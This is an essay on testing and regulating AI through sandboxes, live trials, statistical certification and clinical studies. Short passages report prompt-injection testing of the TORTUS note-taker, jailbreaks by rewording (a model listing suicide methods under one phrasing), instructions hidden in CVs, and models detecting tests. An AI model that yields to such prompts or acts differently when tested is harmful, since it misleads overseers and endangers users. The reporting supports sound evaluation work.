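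The company assesses the ranking tool itself, without a notified body, so an exit report would do little for the company before sale. It could help later, if an authority opened an investigation or a hospital asked for evidence before buying. However, the authority can publish the report only if the company agrees, and companies are more likely to agree when the report is favourable. The report also describes the version in the sandbox, which may differ from the one on sale two years later.

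A presumption of conformity would turn the sandbox into a certification scheme run by officials who had spent months helping the product succeed and might find it awkward to fail it. Without the presumption, small companies may be frustrated that they still have to prove that their product conforms after spending a year with a regulator.

### What the programmes have produced

Regulators use the word "sandbox" for both legal advice and performance testing. Spain's national sandbox pilot for the AI Act, set up by royal decree in November 2023, was mainly about compliance. In 2025 the government selected twelve high-risk systems, and their developers worked through the Act's requirements with advisers. The Spanish AI supervisory agency then published sixteen guides on topics such as risk management and technical documentation. Other companies can use the guides to prepare their own compliance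 files, but the guides do not show how well the twelve systems perform.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a testing programme for medical AI. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the agency received 51 applications for the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and chose seven products. For four of these, the testing consisted of a workshop where regulators, clinicians and other experts discussed difficult scenarios. The developers of the other three also tested their products, both in a controlled setting and in what the agency calls a real-world environment.

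In the Airlock, unlike in the AI Act, the agency uses that phrase to mean testing on past or artificial data in the product's intended setting, separately from patients' care. No patient's treatment depended on the results, and the agency says the tests were not clinical investigations.

One of the three products was TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Its maker, TORTUS AI, certified it as a device in the lowest risk class because it is meant for paperwork. But its language model sometimes adds statements nobody made. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes the company's account of its tests. In one example, the software wrote that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos, although the transcript did not support this. A doctor who believed the note might not consider a lung disease caused by asbestos. The company counted unsupported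 statements as drift from the intended purpose if they could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision.

The company tested two safeguards. One checks the draft note for invented statements and reduces their number. The other screens anything the doctor types into a box for extra context, and is meant to block instructions that would make the software act outside its purpose. In the simulated test, the company role-played consultations and inserted prompts designed to change the software's behaviour. In the other test, it ran real consultations through different settings in the background, without affecting the notes doctors received. The table gives the average share of each note that drifted.

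| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Context filter only | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Check for invented statements only | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Both | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The check for invented statements worked in both settings. The context filter helped in the simulation but had no statistically significant effect on real consultations. The company attributes this to real users rarely typing the instructions the filter is designed to block. In 85% of consultations, they typed no context at all. The filter may still be useful against occasional misuse, but the simulation alone would have led the company to expect a benefit that was not detected in real consultations.

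The problem looks larger when measured by whole notes. With both safeguards off, 39% of real notes contained at least one passage that drifted, compared with 20% with both on. The company also reports 30% for the context filter alone, which would be a sizeable improvement, but the standard deviation given with it fits a value of about 40%, so the 30% is probably a misprint.

These results call for caution because TORTUS AI ran the tests itself and used another language model to judge which passages had drifted. The MHRA concluded from a different Airlock project, an NHS tool that summarises patients' discharge records, that developers should not rely on a language model as the only judge. Testing in the background also can't show how many errors doctors would have corrected before saving the note.

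The third tested product, PANProfiler Colorectal, analyses tissue images to detect cancer. Its maker, Panakeia, compared two versions and found that the newer one performed better while its purpose and risk class stayed the same. The MHRA recommends clearer guidance on when a developer may release such an improvement without a new assessment.

Some of the Airlock's other conclusions are expert opinion. Workshop participants warned that people may check a tool's output less carefully as they come to trust it. This seems likely, and it would apply to recruiters as much as to doctors, but the workshops did not measure it. Participants in one workshop also heard that Octopath, another system for reading tissue images, detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. The figure was an illustration for discussion, and the Airlock did not test Octopath or three other products beyond the workshops.

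An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated the programme and found that participants were highly satisfied. They most consistently asked the regulator to turn what it had learned into clearer guidance for the whole industry. The Airlock's technical experts also wanted six to twelve months for testing, rather than the roughly five available. Article 60 of the AI Act allows up to six months, or up to twelve if the company justifies the extra time.

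The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lets firms test AI on customers. The first group in its AI Live Testing programme had seven firms, including NatWest and Monzo, and the FCA (2026) added eight more in the second, including Barclays and Experian. The second group's projects include investment support, credit score insights and software agents that make payments. According to Retail Banker International (2026), real customers take part in a controlled live market. A technical partner, Advai, helps the firms with risk management and live monitoring. Firms at an earlier stage can explore and experiment in what the FCA (2025) calls its Supercharged Sandbox.

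The second group began testing in April 2026 and will finish by the end of the year, with an evaluation due in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the programme shows that large banks are willing to test AI under a regulator's supervision, but it provides little evidence about whether their systems treat customers well. The evaluation would be most informative if it reported error rates and complaints, and compared customers who dealt with the AI with those who did not.

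### Should the public be the test population?

An objection to all such trials is that members of the public bear the risk while the company gets most of the benefit. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, from the Act's preamble, says that trials outside a sandbox need sufficient guarantees, including informed consent, because of their possible consequences for individuals.

Consent is a weak guarantee for someone who needs a job. The hospital may promise that refusing will not count against an applicant, but the applicant cannot check this. The design of the trial can make this worse, because recruiters who see a ranked list can work out that anyone missing from it has refused. The hospital could prevent this by leaving some consenting applicants off the list at random, so that a missing name would not prove that someone had refused. The company would lose some data, but the consent would be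 more credible.

Consent is weaker still for bystanders. The Act defines a subject of testing as a person who participates in it. In a trial of a driverless car, that plainly includes the passenger but probably not a pedestrian crossing the road in front of the car, who has to rely on the authority that agreed to the testing plan.

Defenders of trials reply that releasing a product without monitoring exposes more people to it with fewer safeguards. For example, once the company has completed its own assessment of the ranking tool, it can sell the tool to hundreds of employers. They must tell applicants that they use it but do not need anyone's consent. No authority has to approve each use, no time limit applies, and employers do not have to keep a vacancy open in case the ranking was wrong. A few hundred applicants in a trial of the tool would therefore have much stronger protection than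 the many thousands ranked after its release.

I find no good answer to this reply when the product is going on sale anyway.

The case for a live trial is less convincing when a company could get the same information without exposing anyone to risk. TORTUS AI measured invented statements by running the software in the background, and the hospital could do something similar by having the tool rank applications without showing recruiters the rankings. A background test can't show how recruiters respond to the rankings, so a live trial may still be necessary. But an authority could reasonably ask for the background test first, and refuse the live trial if the tool ranks qualified women too low in that test.

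The reply also depends on someone acting on the results. If the company finds a problem in the trial and sells the tool unchanged, the applicants who took part accepted a risk for nothing. Article 60 requires the company to report the final outcome to the authority. This gives the authority a reason to examine the finished product closely, but the article does not require it to do so.

### The dispute over waiving rules

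In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2025, the SANDBOX Act, that would create a more far-reaching kind of sandbox. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that stand in the way of its AI product. It would have to describe the expected benefits, the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it planned to reduce those risks. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

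Supporters argue that agencies wrote many rules before current AI existed, and that some of those rules block useful products without protecting anybody. For example, requiring a human to perform a check may make little sense if software performs it more reliably. A temporary waiver would let a company demonstrate this, and Congress could then change the rule permanently. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would treat Americans as test subjects and let companies avoid accountability.

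The objection is stronger here than against Article 60. A trial under the AI Act lasts a year at most and normally needs each participant's consent, while a waiver could last a decade and cover ordinary customers. After ten years, a product is simply on the market under different rules. Much would depend on which rules the government waived. Waiving a duty to record hiring rates by sex, for instance, would remove the data needed to find out whether a ranking tool harmed women. A waiver produces useful evidence only if the company has to measure what happens without the rule, preferably in comparison with a group to whom the rule still applies.

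On 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes for all kinds of innovation (Divissenko, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026). EU member states agreed on common principles in December, according to The Brussels Times (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Sandboxes may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Governments should set clear conditions on who can take part and who is liable, and have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The recommendation also encourages countries to run sandboxes across borders and to analyse the results.

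Divissenko sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, with rules that repeatedly prove unnecessary in sandboxes becoming candidates for repeal. This could be a sensible way to find bad rules, but companies that volunteer for a sandbox know that a regulator is watching and may behave better than the companies for which legislators wrote the rules. The recommendation is not binding and can't override the AI Act, so a government could not use it to excuse the software company from asking the hospital's applicants for consent.

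## What can a test before release prove?

A laboratory test puts no job applicant at risk, so regulators have good reason to learn what they can from one before allowing a trial on people. Suppose the maker of the ranking tool wants to show that the tool rarely gives a good applicant a low rank. For each of 300 past vacancies, the company randomly picks one applicant whom experienced recruiters judged qualified, then has the tool rank everyone who applied. It counts an error whenever the tool ranks that applicant in the bottom half of the list.

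If the tool makes no errors in the test, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% for cases drawn at random from the same population. It can't say that the tool never makes this error, or anything about other populations.

### Where the 1% comes from

Nobody knows the true error rate, so call it p. The tool handles one random case correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the tool would get through 300 cases without an error only 4.9% of the time, and a higher p would make a clean run rarer still. By convention, statisticians reject any error rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

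p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A single error weakens the claim considerably. A company that expects one error and still wants a bound of 1% needs 473 cases.

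The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests. If twenty companies each tested a tool with an error rate of exactly 1%, about one would get a clean result by luck. One company could get a clean result the same way by testing twenty versions, each on a fresh sample, and reporting only the best.

The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred applicants for the same two vacancies would give much weaker evidence than one applicant from each of 300 vacancies, because if the tool misinterprets a job description, its results may be wrong for every applicant for that job.

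### Applicants missing from the sample

Suppose all 300 vacancies came from banks and insurers, and nobody in the test had a long career break. In use, a fifth of qualified applicants have had such a break. The tool puts 10% of them in the bottom half, compared with 1% of other qualified applicants. The true error rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, nearly three times the bound.

The company's arithmetic was correct, and the bound still holds for applicants without career breaks. But even 30,000 error-free cases from banks and insurers would not show how often the tool makes errors on the fifth of applicants who have career breaks. A random sample of 300 from everyone the tool will assess would include about 60 people with career breaks, and the chance of it producing no errors would be about 1 in 5,000.

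An average can also hide who is affected by the errors. Here, the fifth of applicants who have career breaks receive 71% of them. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, gives a similar example from manufacturing. A system looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If inspectors pick test parts at random, the system can score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the system gets at least 60% of the red parts right, but the score no longer estimates how often the system errs in the factory.

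An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the company also states how it chose the cases. The company behind the ranking tool could report two figures, one for a random sample of all qualified applicants and one for an extra sample of people with career breaks.

### A proposal to make the test the core of the assessment

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms wanted the AI Act to require this kind of evidence. EU legislators were still negotiating the text, and the three complained that the draft demanded a huge volume of documentation but no testable level of quality. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells certification and so stood to gain from such a requirement, but their argument does not depend on that interest.

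A programmer can often explain why a hand-written rule works, but a developer who trains a model with millions of parameters can't predict from the training how it will treat a new case. The model may fail on one input even if it handles several similar ones well. Nessler and colleagues therefore conclude that someone has to measure the finished model on random cases, much as researchers measure whether a drug works in a randomised trial.

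- **A definition of the application domain** that explains how to draw one random case at a time. "Ranking applicants for office jobs" states a purpose but gives no such recipe. "Choose at random an office vacancy that a German employer with over 50 staff advertised last year, and take every application" does, and two independent recruiters would understand it in roughly the same way.
- **Minimum performance requirements** that follow from a risk analysis. The developer decides how often each harm may happen, and that figure becomes the pass mark.
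- **A statistical test on independent random cases**, which the tester draws after the developer has finished training the model. Neither the model nor the engineers may have seen them.

The last condition rules out a fixed official test set. If every hiring tool had to pass a test using the same 300 applications, developers would eventually learn about them, and a good score would then show only that a tool could rank those 300.

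The AI Act as adopted makes the company choose its measure and threshold before testing, and it requires "sufficiently representative" data. But it does not require random sampling or a statement of confidence, and Schweighofer and colleagues note that nobody has yet defined exactly what representative means for the complex data that these models process. The company could test the tool on whatever applications it already has and report 99% accuracy. The proposal would be a substantial improvement because an inspector could follow the company's own procedure, draw new cases and try to refute the figure, instead of only reading a file.

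The proposal would not settle who decides what is good enough, because the developer would still set the pass mark. It is also too dismissive of rules about training data. Nessler and colleagues call such rules futile at best, since a balanced training set does not guarantee a fair model and only a test of the finished model can reveal discrimination. Those reasons are correct, but an inspector who knows that no hospital supplied training records can use that fact to decide which applicants to test first.

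They acknowledge that the method has other limits. It suits "locked" systems, which stay the same between assessments, because any update can make a model better or worse and only a new test can show which. Testing on random cases also reveals little about how the system holds up against people who deliberately search for an input that breaks it. High confidence may require a large and expensive sample.

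The company can also sample only past vacancies. If applicants start using new software to write their CVs, even a random sample of last year's applications will misrepresent next year's.

### What followed the proposal

TÜV AUSTRIA had already been developing an audit catalogue with the Linz researchers, and built the three elements into it. Schweighofer and colleagues show why test size matters. Suppose a system must be more than 90% accurate, and it gets 94% of the test cases right. It passes at the usual 5% significance level with 188 correct answers out of 200, but not with 94 out of 100, because a system that was only 90% accurate would do at least that well on the smaller test about 12% of the time.

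A small test will therefore often fail good products too. With 100 cases, a system has to get at least 96 right to pass, and one whose true accuracy is 94% would pass only about 28% of the time. A developer with a good product has a reason to pay for a larger sample.

Testing many requirements can raise the chance that a system passes one it does not meet. If a system fell just short of ten requirements, and the company tested each independently at the 5% level, the system would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore want the 5% limit to apply to the chance of any such error across all the tests.

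The white paper's list of mistakes from real audits suggests that many developers get the basics wrong. One system was trained and tested only on German, Austrian and Swiss data, although its maker meant to sell it across Europe. Some developers used image filters to imitate certain operating conditions and never tested on pictures taken in those conditions. Others put frames from the same video into both the training and the test data, so the model was tested on images much like those it had trained on. The white paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how common each mistake is. But an outsider could find all of them before anyone used the product.

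The audit is still a private scheme and does not count as an official assessment under the AI Act. Official guidance on measurement will take some time, since the only harmonised standard so far covers quality management. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, work on a European accuracy standard and a robustness standard began on 4 August 2026. An earlier draft still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but DIN now describes its content as guidance on transparency. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

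### A certificate with a number on it

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, would have a public authority, rather than the developer, set the pass mark before any test. The authority would fix the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances, such as glare on a camera lens, within which the system must keep giving the right answer. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which a government sets knowing that some people will still die in accidents below it. The developer would then have to show by a statistical test that the system stays within the limit. The test needs only the system's outputs, so an outsider could repeat it without seeing how the system works.

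The test combines two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. For a network that detects pedestrians, RoMA starts from one photograph that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly altered copies, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and transforms them if they don't. From the curve, it estimates how often a wrong answer would be confident enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a safety margin. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a random sample's average is likely to be from the true average.

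Assuming a bell curve lets RoMA estimate failures too rare to appear among the altered copies, which simple counting can't do. It is also the riskiest assumption, because the rarest failures lie beyond the most extreme score in the sample, where nobody can check the curve.

The results so far are encouraging for modest targets. Researchers compared RoMA with an exact calculation on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for the exact method to work. RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not hold. The estimates were still close in the two cases that Levy and Perl report: 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, and 93.94% against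 93.84%.

Levy and Perl's main example, an automatic emergency brake, is much less convincing. They borrow aviation's target of one failure per billion hours and describe a test procedure, but they don't report a measured failure rate for any real brake. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 billion billion photographs, which would take a computer more than 70 years to check at a billion per second. Even then, the result would be a failure rate per photograph, whereas the target is per hour, and a car's camera takes many thousands of photographs an hour. A margin of one percentage point would require only about 23,000 photographs, which is practical, but that margin is far too loose for a brake.

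The certificate also leaves out errors on the original photographs, such as a missed pedestrian, because gRoMA starts only from photographs that the network classifies correctly. For the ranking tool, the same method could show that a typing error rarely moves an applicant down the list, but not that the applicant was ranked correctly to begin with. A regulator would also need the test that Nessler and colleagues propose.

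| | Nessler and colleagues | Levy and Perl |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pass mark | The developer, from a risk analysis | A public authority, before the test |
| What the test measures | Errors on random cases from the intended use | How often small disturbances turn a right answer into a wrong one |
| Main assumption | The cases come at random from the right population | The same, and the scores follow a bell curve |
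| Evidence so far | TÜV AUSTRIA's audits | Checks on small networks and an illustration |

Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow cluster of catastrophic failures and that the certificate lapses when conditions move outside the agreed range. They suggest trying the procedure on real systems in regulatory sandboxes before any government writes it into law. Their most useful contribution is requiring an authority to publish an acceptable failure rate. An authority could publish such a rate for hiring tools without using RoMA.

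### The same request in twenty wordings

Some researchers doubt that any test before release can support approval. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) criticize benchmarks in particular, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They contrast these with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics well enough to infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a good score on some questions doesn't guarantee a good score on others.

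Researchers tested 11 language models on requests from AIRBench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse. They chose 160 requests, ten from each of 16 categories, and wrote each in 20 wordings that changed the surrounding instructions or punctuation but kept the meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of the 35,200 responses was a refusal. In one example, a model refused to list suicide methods under one wording but listed them under another. For most models, the safety scores on the best and worst wordings were at least 5 percentage points apart. The gap reached 20 points for Mixtral 8x7B.

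A gap of 5 points is only eight of the 160 requests, and some of it may be chance, because a model can respond differently to exactly the same words. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) likens a verdict from one response to a coin flip when the model answers acceptably about half the time. If that were true of just 16 of the 160 requests, 20 runs of a single wording would typically produce a gap of nearly 5 points. Stanovsky and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary when the wording stays the same.

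The paper's comparison of wordings in pairs is better evidence. For the median model, scores differed significantly in 11 of 45 pairs, when chance alone would produce about two. The paper does not explain why it counted 45 pairs, since 20 wordings make 190. Even so, wording very probably did affect the scores.

Scoring can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt's wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines scoring programs that mark a correct answer wrong because its format is unexpected. Stanovsky and colleagues avoided this by using a language model to judge the answers, though such judges also make mistakes.

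The researchers conclude from these results that approval based on benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems". The experiment shows that a regulator should not trust a score from one wording, but it doesn't rule out approval based on other tests before release. It was itself a laboratory test, and it found the dangerous responses without exposing any user to them. A regulator who required 20 wordings would have seen the same responses.

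Even without a theory, random sampling supports a claim about the population that the sample came from, though a tester can't extend the result to cases unlike those in the sample. Nessler and colleagues also start from the premise that nobody can predict what a trained model will do, but they conclude that testing is indispensable. Even Gadi Perl, one of the researchers behind the experiment, later proposed the statistical certificate with Levy, and the two cite the experiment as a reason to test systems more rigorously before release.

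### Can sampling solve the wording problem?

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025), from Stanovsky's group, describes how to estimate the average and spread of a model's score across all wordings with the same meaning. The tester first runs one model on many wordings, such as 100, then calculates how small a random subset could be and still usually give nearly the same result (in the paper, within 0.01 at least 90% of the time). The tester then runs every model on a subset of that size. Testing a small, cheap model first can show how many wordings a larger one needs, which reduces the cost.

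They tried this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The models' scores often overlapped so much that someone could make a favoured model come first by choosing the wording. A regulator who let a seller choose the wording would invite this. The five were leading models in early 2025, and neither experiment covers the much stronger models of late 2026, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

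Sampling answers the objection for ordinary users only if the sample reflects how they write. Lior and colleagues treat every wording as equally likely, but real people use some wordings more than others. If frightened or badly educated users tend to choose the wordings on which a model fails, the average over all wordings will overstate the model's performance. The tester therefore has to know how people write to the system, and the best source is a record of what they have written.

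Random prompts can show how a model responds to typical first questions, but they can't predict how it will hold up against users who keep trying to make it fail. Suppose a model gives a dangerous response to 1% of wordings. Someone who tries 100 random wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous response, and someone who learns from each refusal will do better. Nessler and colleagues make this point about chatbots. To test for that, testers have to search for failures too, and if they find none, that doesn't prove that nobody else will.

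For high-risk uses, Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require a human in the loop and audits of what the system produces in real use. For other uses, they would rely on warnings to users. Audits of real outputs would catch failures that no tester had thought of, but only after the system had produced them. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that a human overseer can end up approving outputs without checking them, and Nessler and colleagues describe users who mistrust a system at first and trust it too much later. Neither paper measures how many errors a human would catch. A regulator who relied on a recruiter's oversight instead of a benchmark would still have to find out whether the recruiter corrects the tool's errors.

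### Questions for the laboratory and questions for use

Laboratory tests work best when the tester already knows what to look for. The company can give the ranking tool pairs of applications that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name, or hide an instruction to the software in a CV. An engineer can expose a braking system to low sun hundreds of times in an afternoon, while a driver might meet the worst angle once a year. A single failure proves that the system can fail in that way, and the developer can fix the fault before anyone gets hurt. These tests deliberately include more difficult cases than normal use does, so they don't show how often the system will fail on the road or in the office.

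The laboratory is also the best place to compare two versions of a product, because testers can run both on the same cases. Suppose a new version of the ranking tool corrects 20 of the old version's errors on a set of applications and makes 4 new ones. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 650 tests. The company can be confident that the new version is better for this population, even if it doesn't know either version's exact error rate. A fixed benchmark works well for such comparisons until developers start tuning their products to it. The results can also mislead if a model can detect that it is being tested.

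Other questions need evidence from use. Only observing real recruiters can show whether they read past the first ten names, and whether they still do after six months. A test designed around a list of hazards will not cover those that nobody listed. Detecting very rare failures may take more cases than a laboratory can supply. A background trial in real workplaces, such as the trial of the note-taking software TORTUS, can provide some of this evidence before sale.

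The random test depends on facts about use. To draw a fair sample, the company has to know who applies to hospitals and what proportion of them have career breaks. It can estimate this from old records if a hospital will share them. When a product creates a new use, as the first chatbots did, there are no old records, so the company has to guess at the population until people start using the product.

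## What has testing in use found that earlier evidence missed?

Medicine and education offer the best evidence because researchers there have measured AI systems in several settings and can compare the results with earlier claims. One hospital alert was far less accurate than its developer had reported. AI support in breast screening still performed well in a large trial. Results for AI tutors ranged from clear gains to lower grades.

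### A sepsis alert in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation that tested the scores against records of which patients developed sepsis. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

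Researchers often summarise accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

The model had not gone through pre-market review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. The case therefore shows a gap between a developer's figures and performance in use, not a failure of regulatory review. A reviewer who required external validation might well have found the problem using stored records.

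*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Epic had also checked the model against labels that did not follow the clinical definition of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model also missed most cases in two county emergency departments, and that about half its alerts came after sepsis had begun.

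Nurses at Michigan had earlier reported a different problem, too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the university responded by pausing the alerts in April 2020, weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Distribution shift may have made the model less accurate, but even correct alerts can overwhelm staff when a ward is full of very sick patients.

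Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, while the old version ran silently on the same patients. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
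|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere it was tested, and Epic's own figures for it (0.83 to 0.86) were close to the independent results. But a hospital can't safely copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of cases.

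The last row of the table covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the hospital had a blood count for them. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores at that stage. The AUC figures therefore do not measure how well the model would have worked for almost a third of Michigan's sepsis patients.

False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that starts in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the new version had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. The second figure is closer to what nurses experience, because they have to decide whether to act on the score in front of them.

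By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one. Publishing a poor result evidently does not remove a product from use. The new study did not measure whether either version saves lives.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed a system that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were clear enough to grade.

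Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed the system in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to assess, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. A patient with a rejected photograph might have to travel to a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because each image had to reach a remote server.

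The study by Beede and colleagues shows that the earlier accuracy figures applied to fewer patients than a reader might assume. If a system rejects a fifth of photographs and reads 95% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of all photographs. The study does not show that the system misread clear images, because it did not measure accuracy or use a comparison group.

The system later did well in live use in the national programme. When it flagged a patient, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the retina specialists who checked the images. In NZ Optics, Beede recommended evaluating such systems in clinics before deploying them widely.

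### Recalls of authorised devices

The FDA has authorised most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It does not require a trial on people. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. In a recall, a company corrects a device or removes it from use, usually because of a fault.

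Of the AI medical devices studied, 60 (6.3%) had at least one recall. There were 182 recalls in total, and 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that pre-market review let through some products that more clinical testing might have stopped. Companies that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. Faults are more likely to surface in widely used devices, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for how widely each device was used. Differences in use could help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Some companies may also have done validation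 that the FDA's public summaries don't mention. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

A newer analysis of 903 authorised devices reached a similar result. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The two studies probably cover many of the same devices, so they are not independent confirmations. Ren and Caiani also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use had about three times the recall rate of others. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost no difference to more than ten times the rate, but if it is roughly right, some failures depend on how staff use a device.

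Recalls are a poor measure of how well devices work, because someone has to notice a fault, trace it to the device and report it. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so a company that fixed an error through such an update would look as if it had never made one. The 890 devices without a recall may include some that are excellent and others that nobody has checked.

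### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by a commercial AI system. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

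*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Its main question was whether AI support led to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening finds nothing and before the next one is due. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates of these cancers, and epocrates summarises the accuracy results.

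| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29%.

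AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The true effect could be anywhere from about a third fewer interval cancers to a fifth more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did. This is valuable because a screening programme short of radiologists could save much of their time without a large loss of safety.

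The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these might never have harmed the women, and finding those would raise the measured sensitivity but lead to unnecessary treatment. Women in the AI group had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, though these comparisons rest on even smaller numbers.

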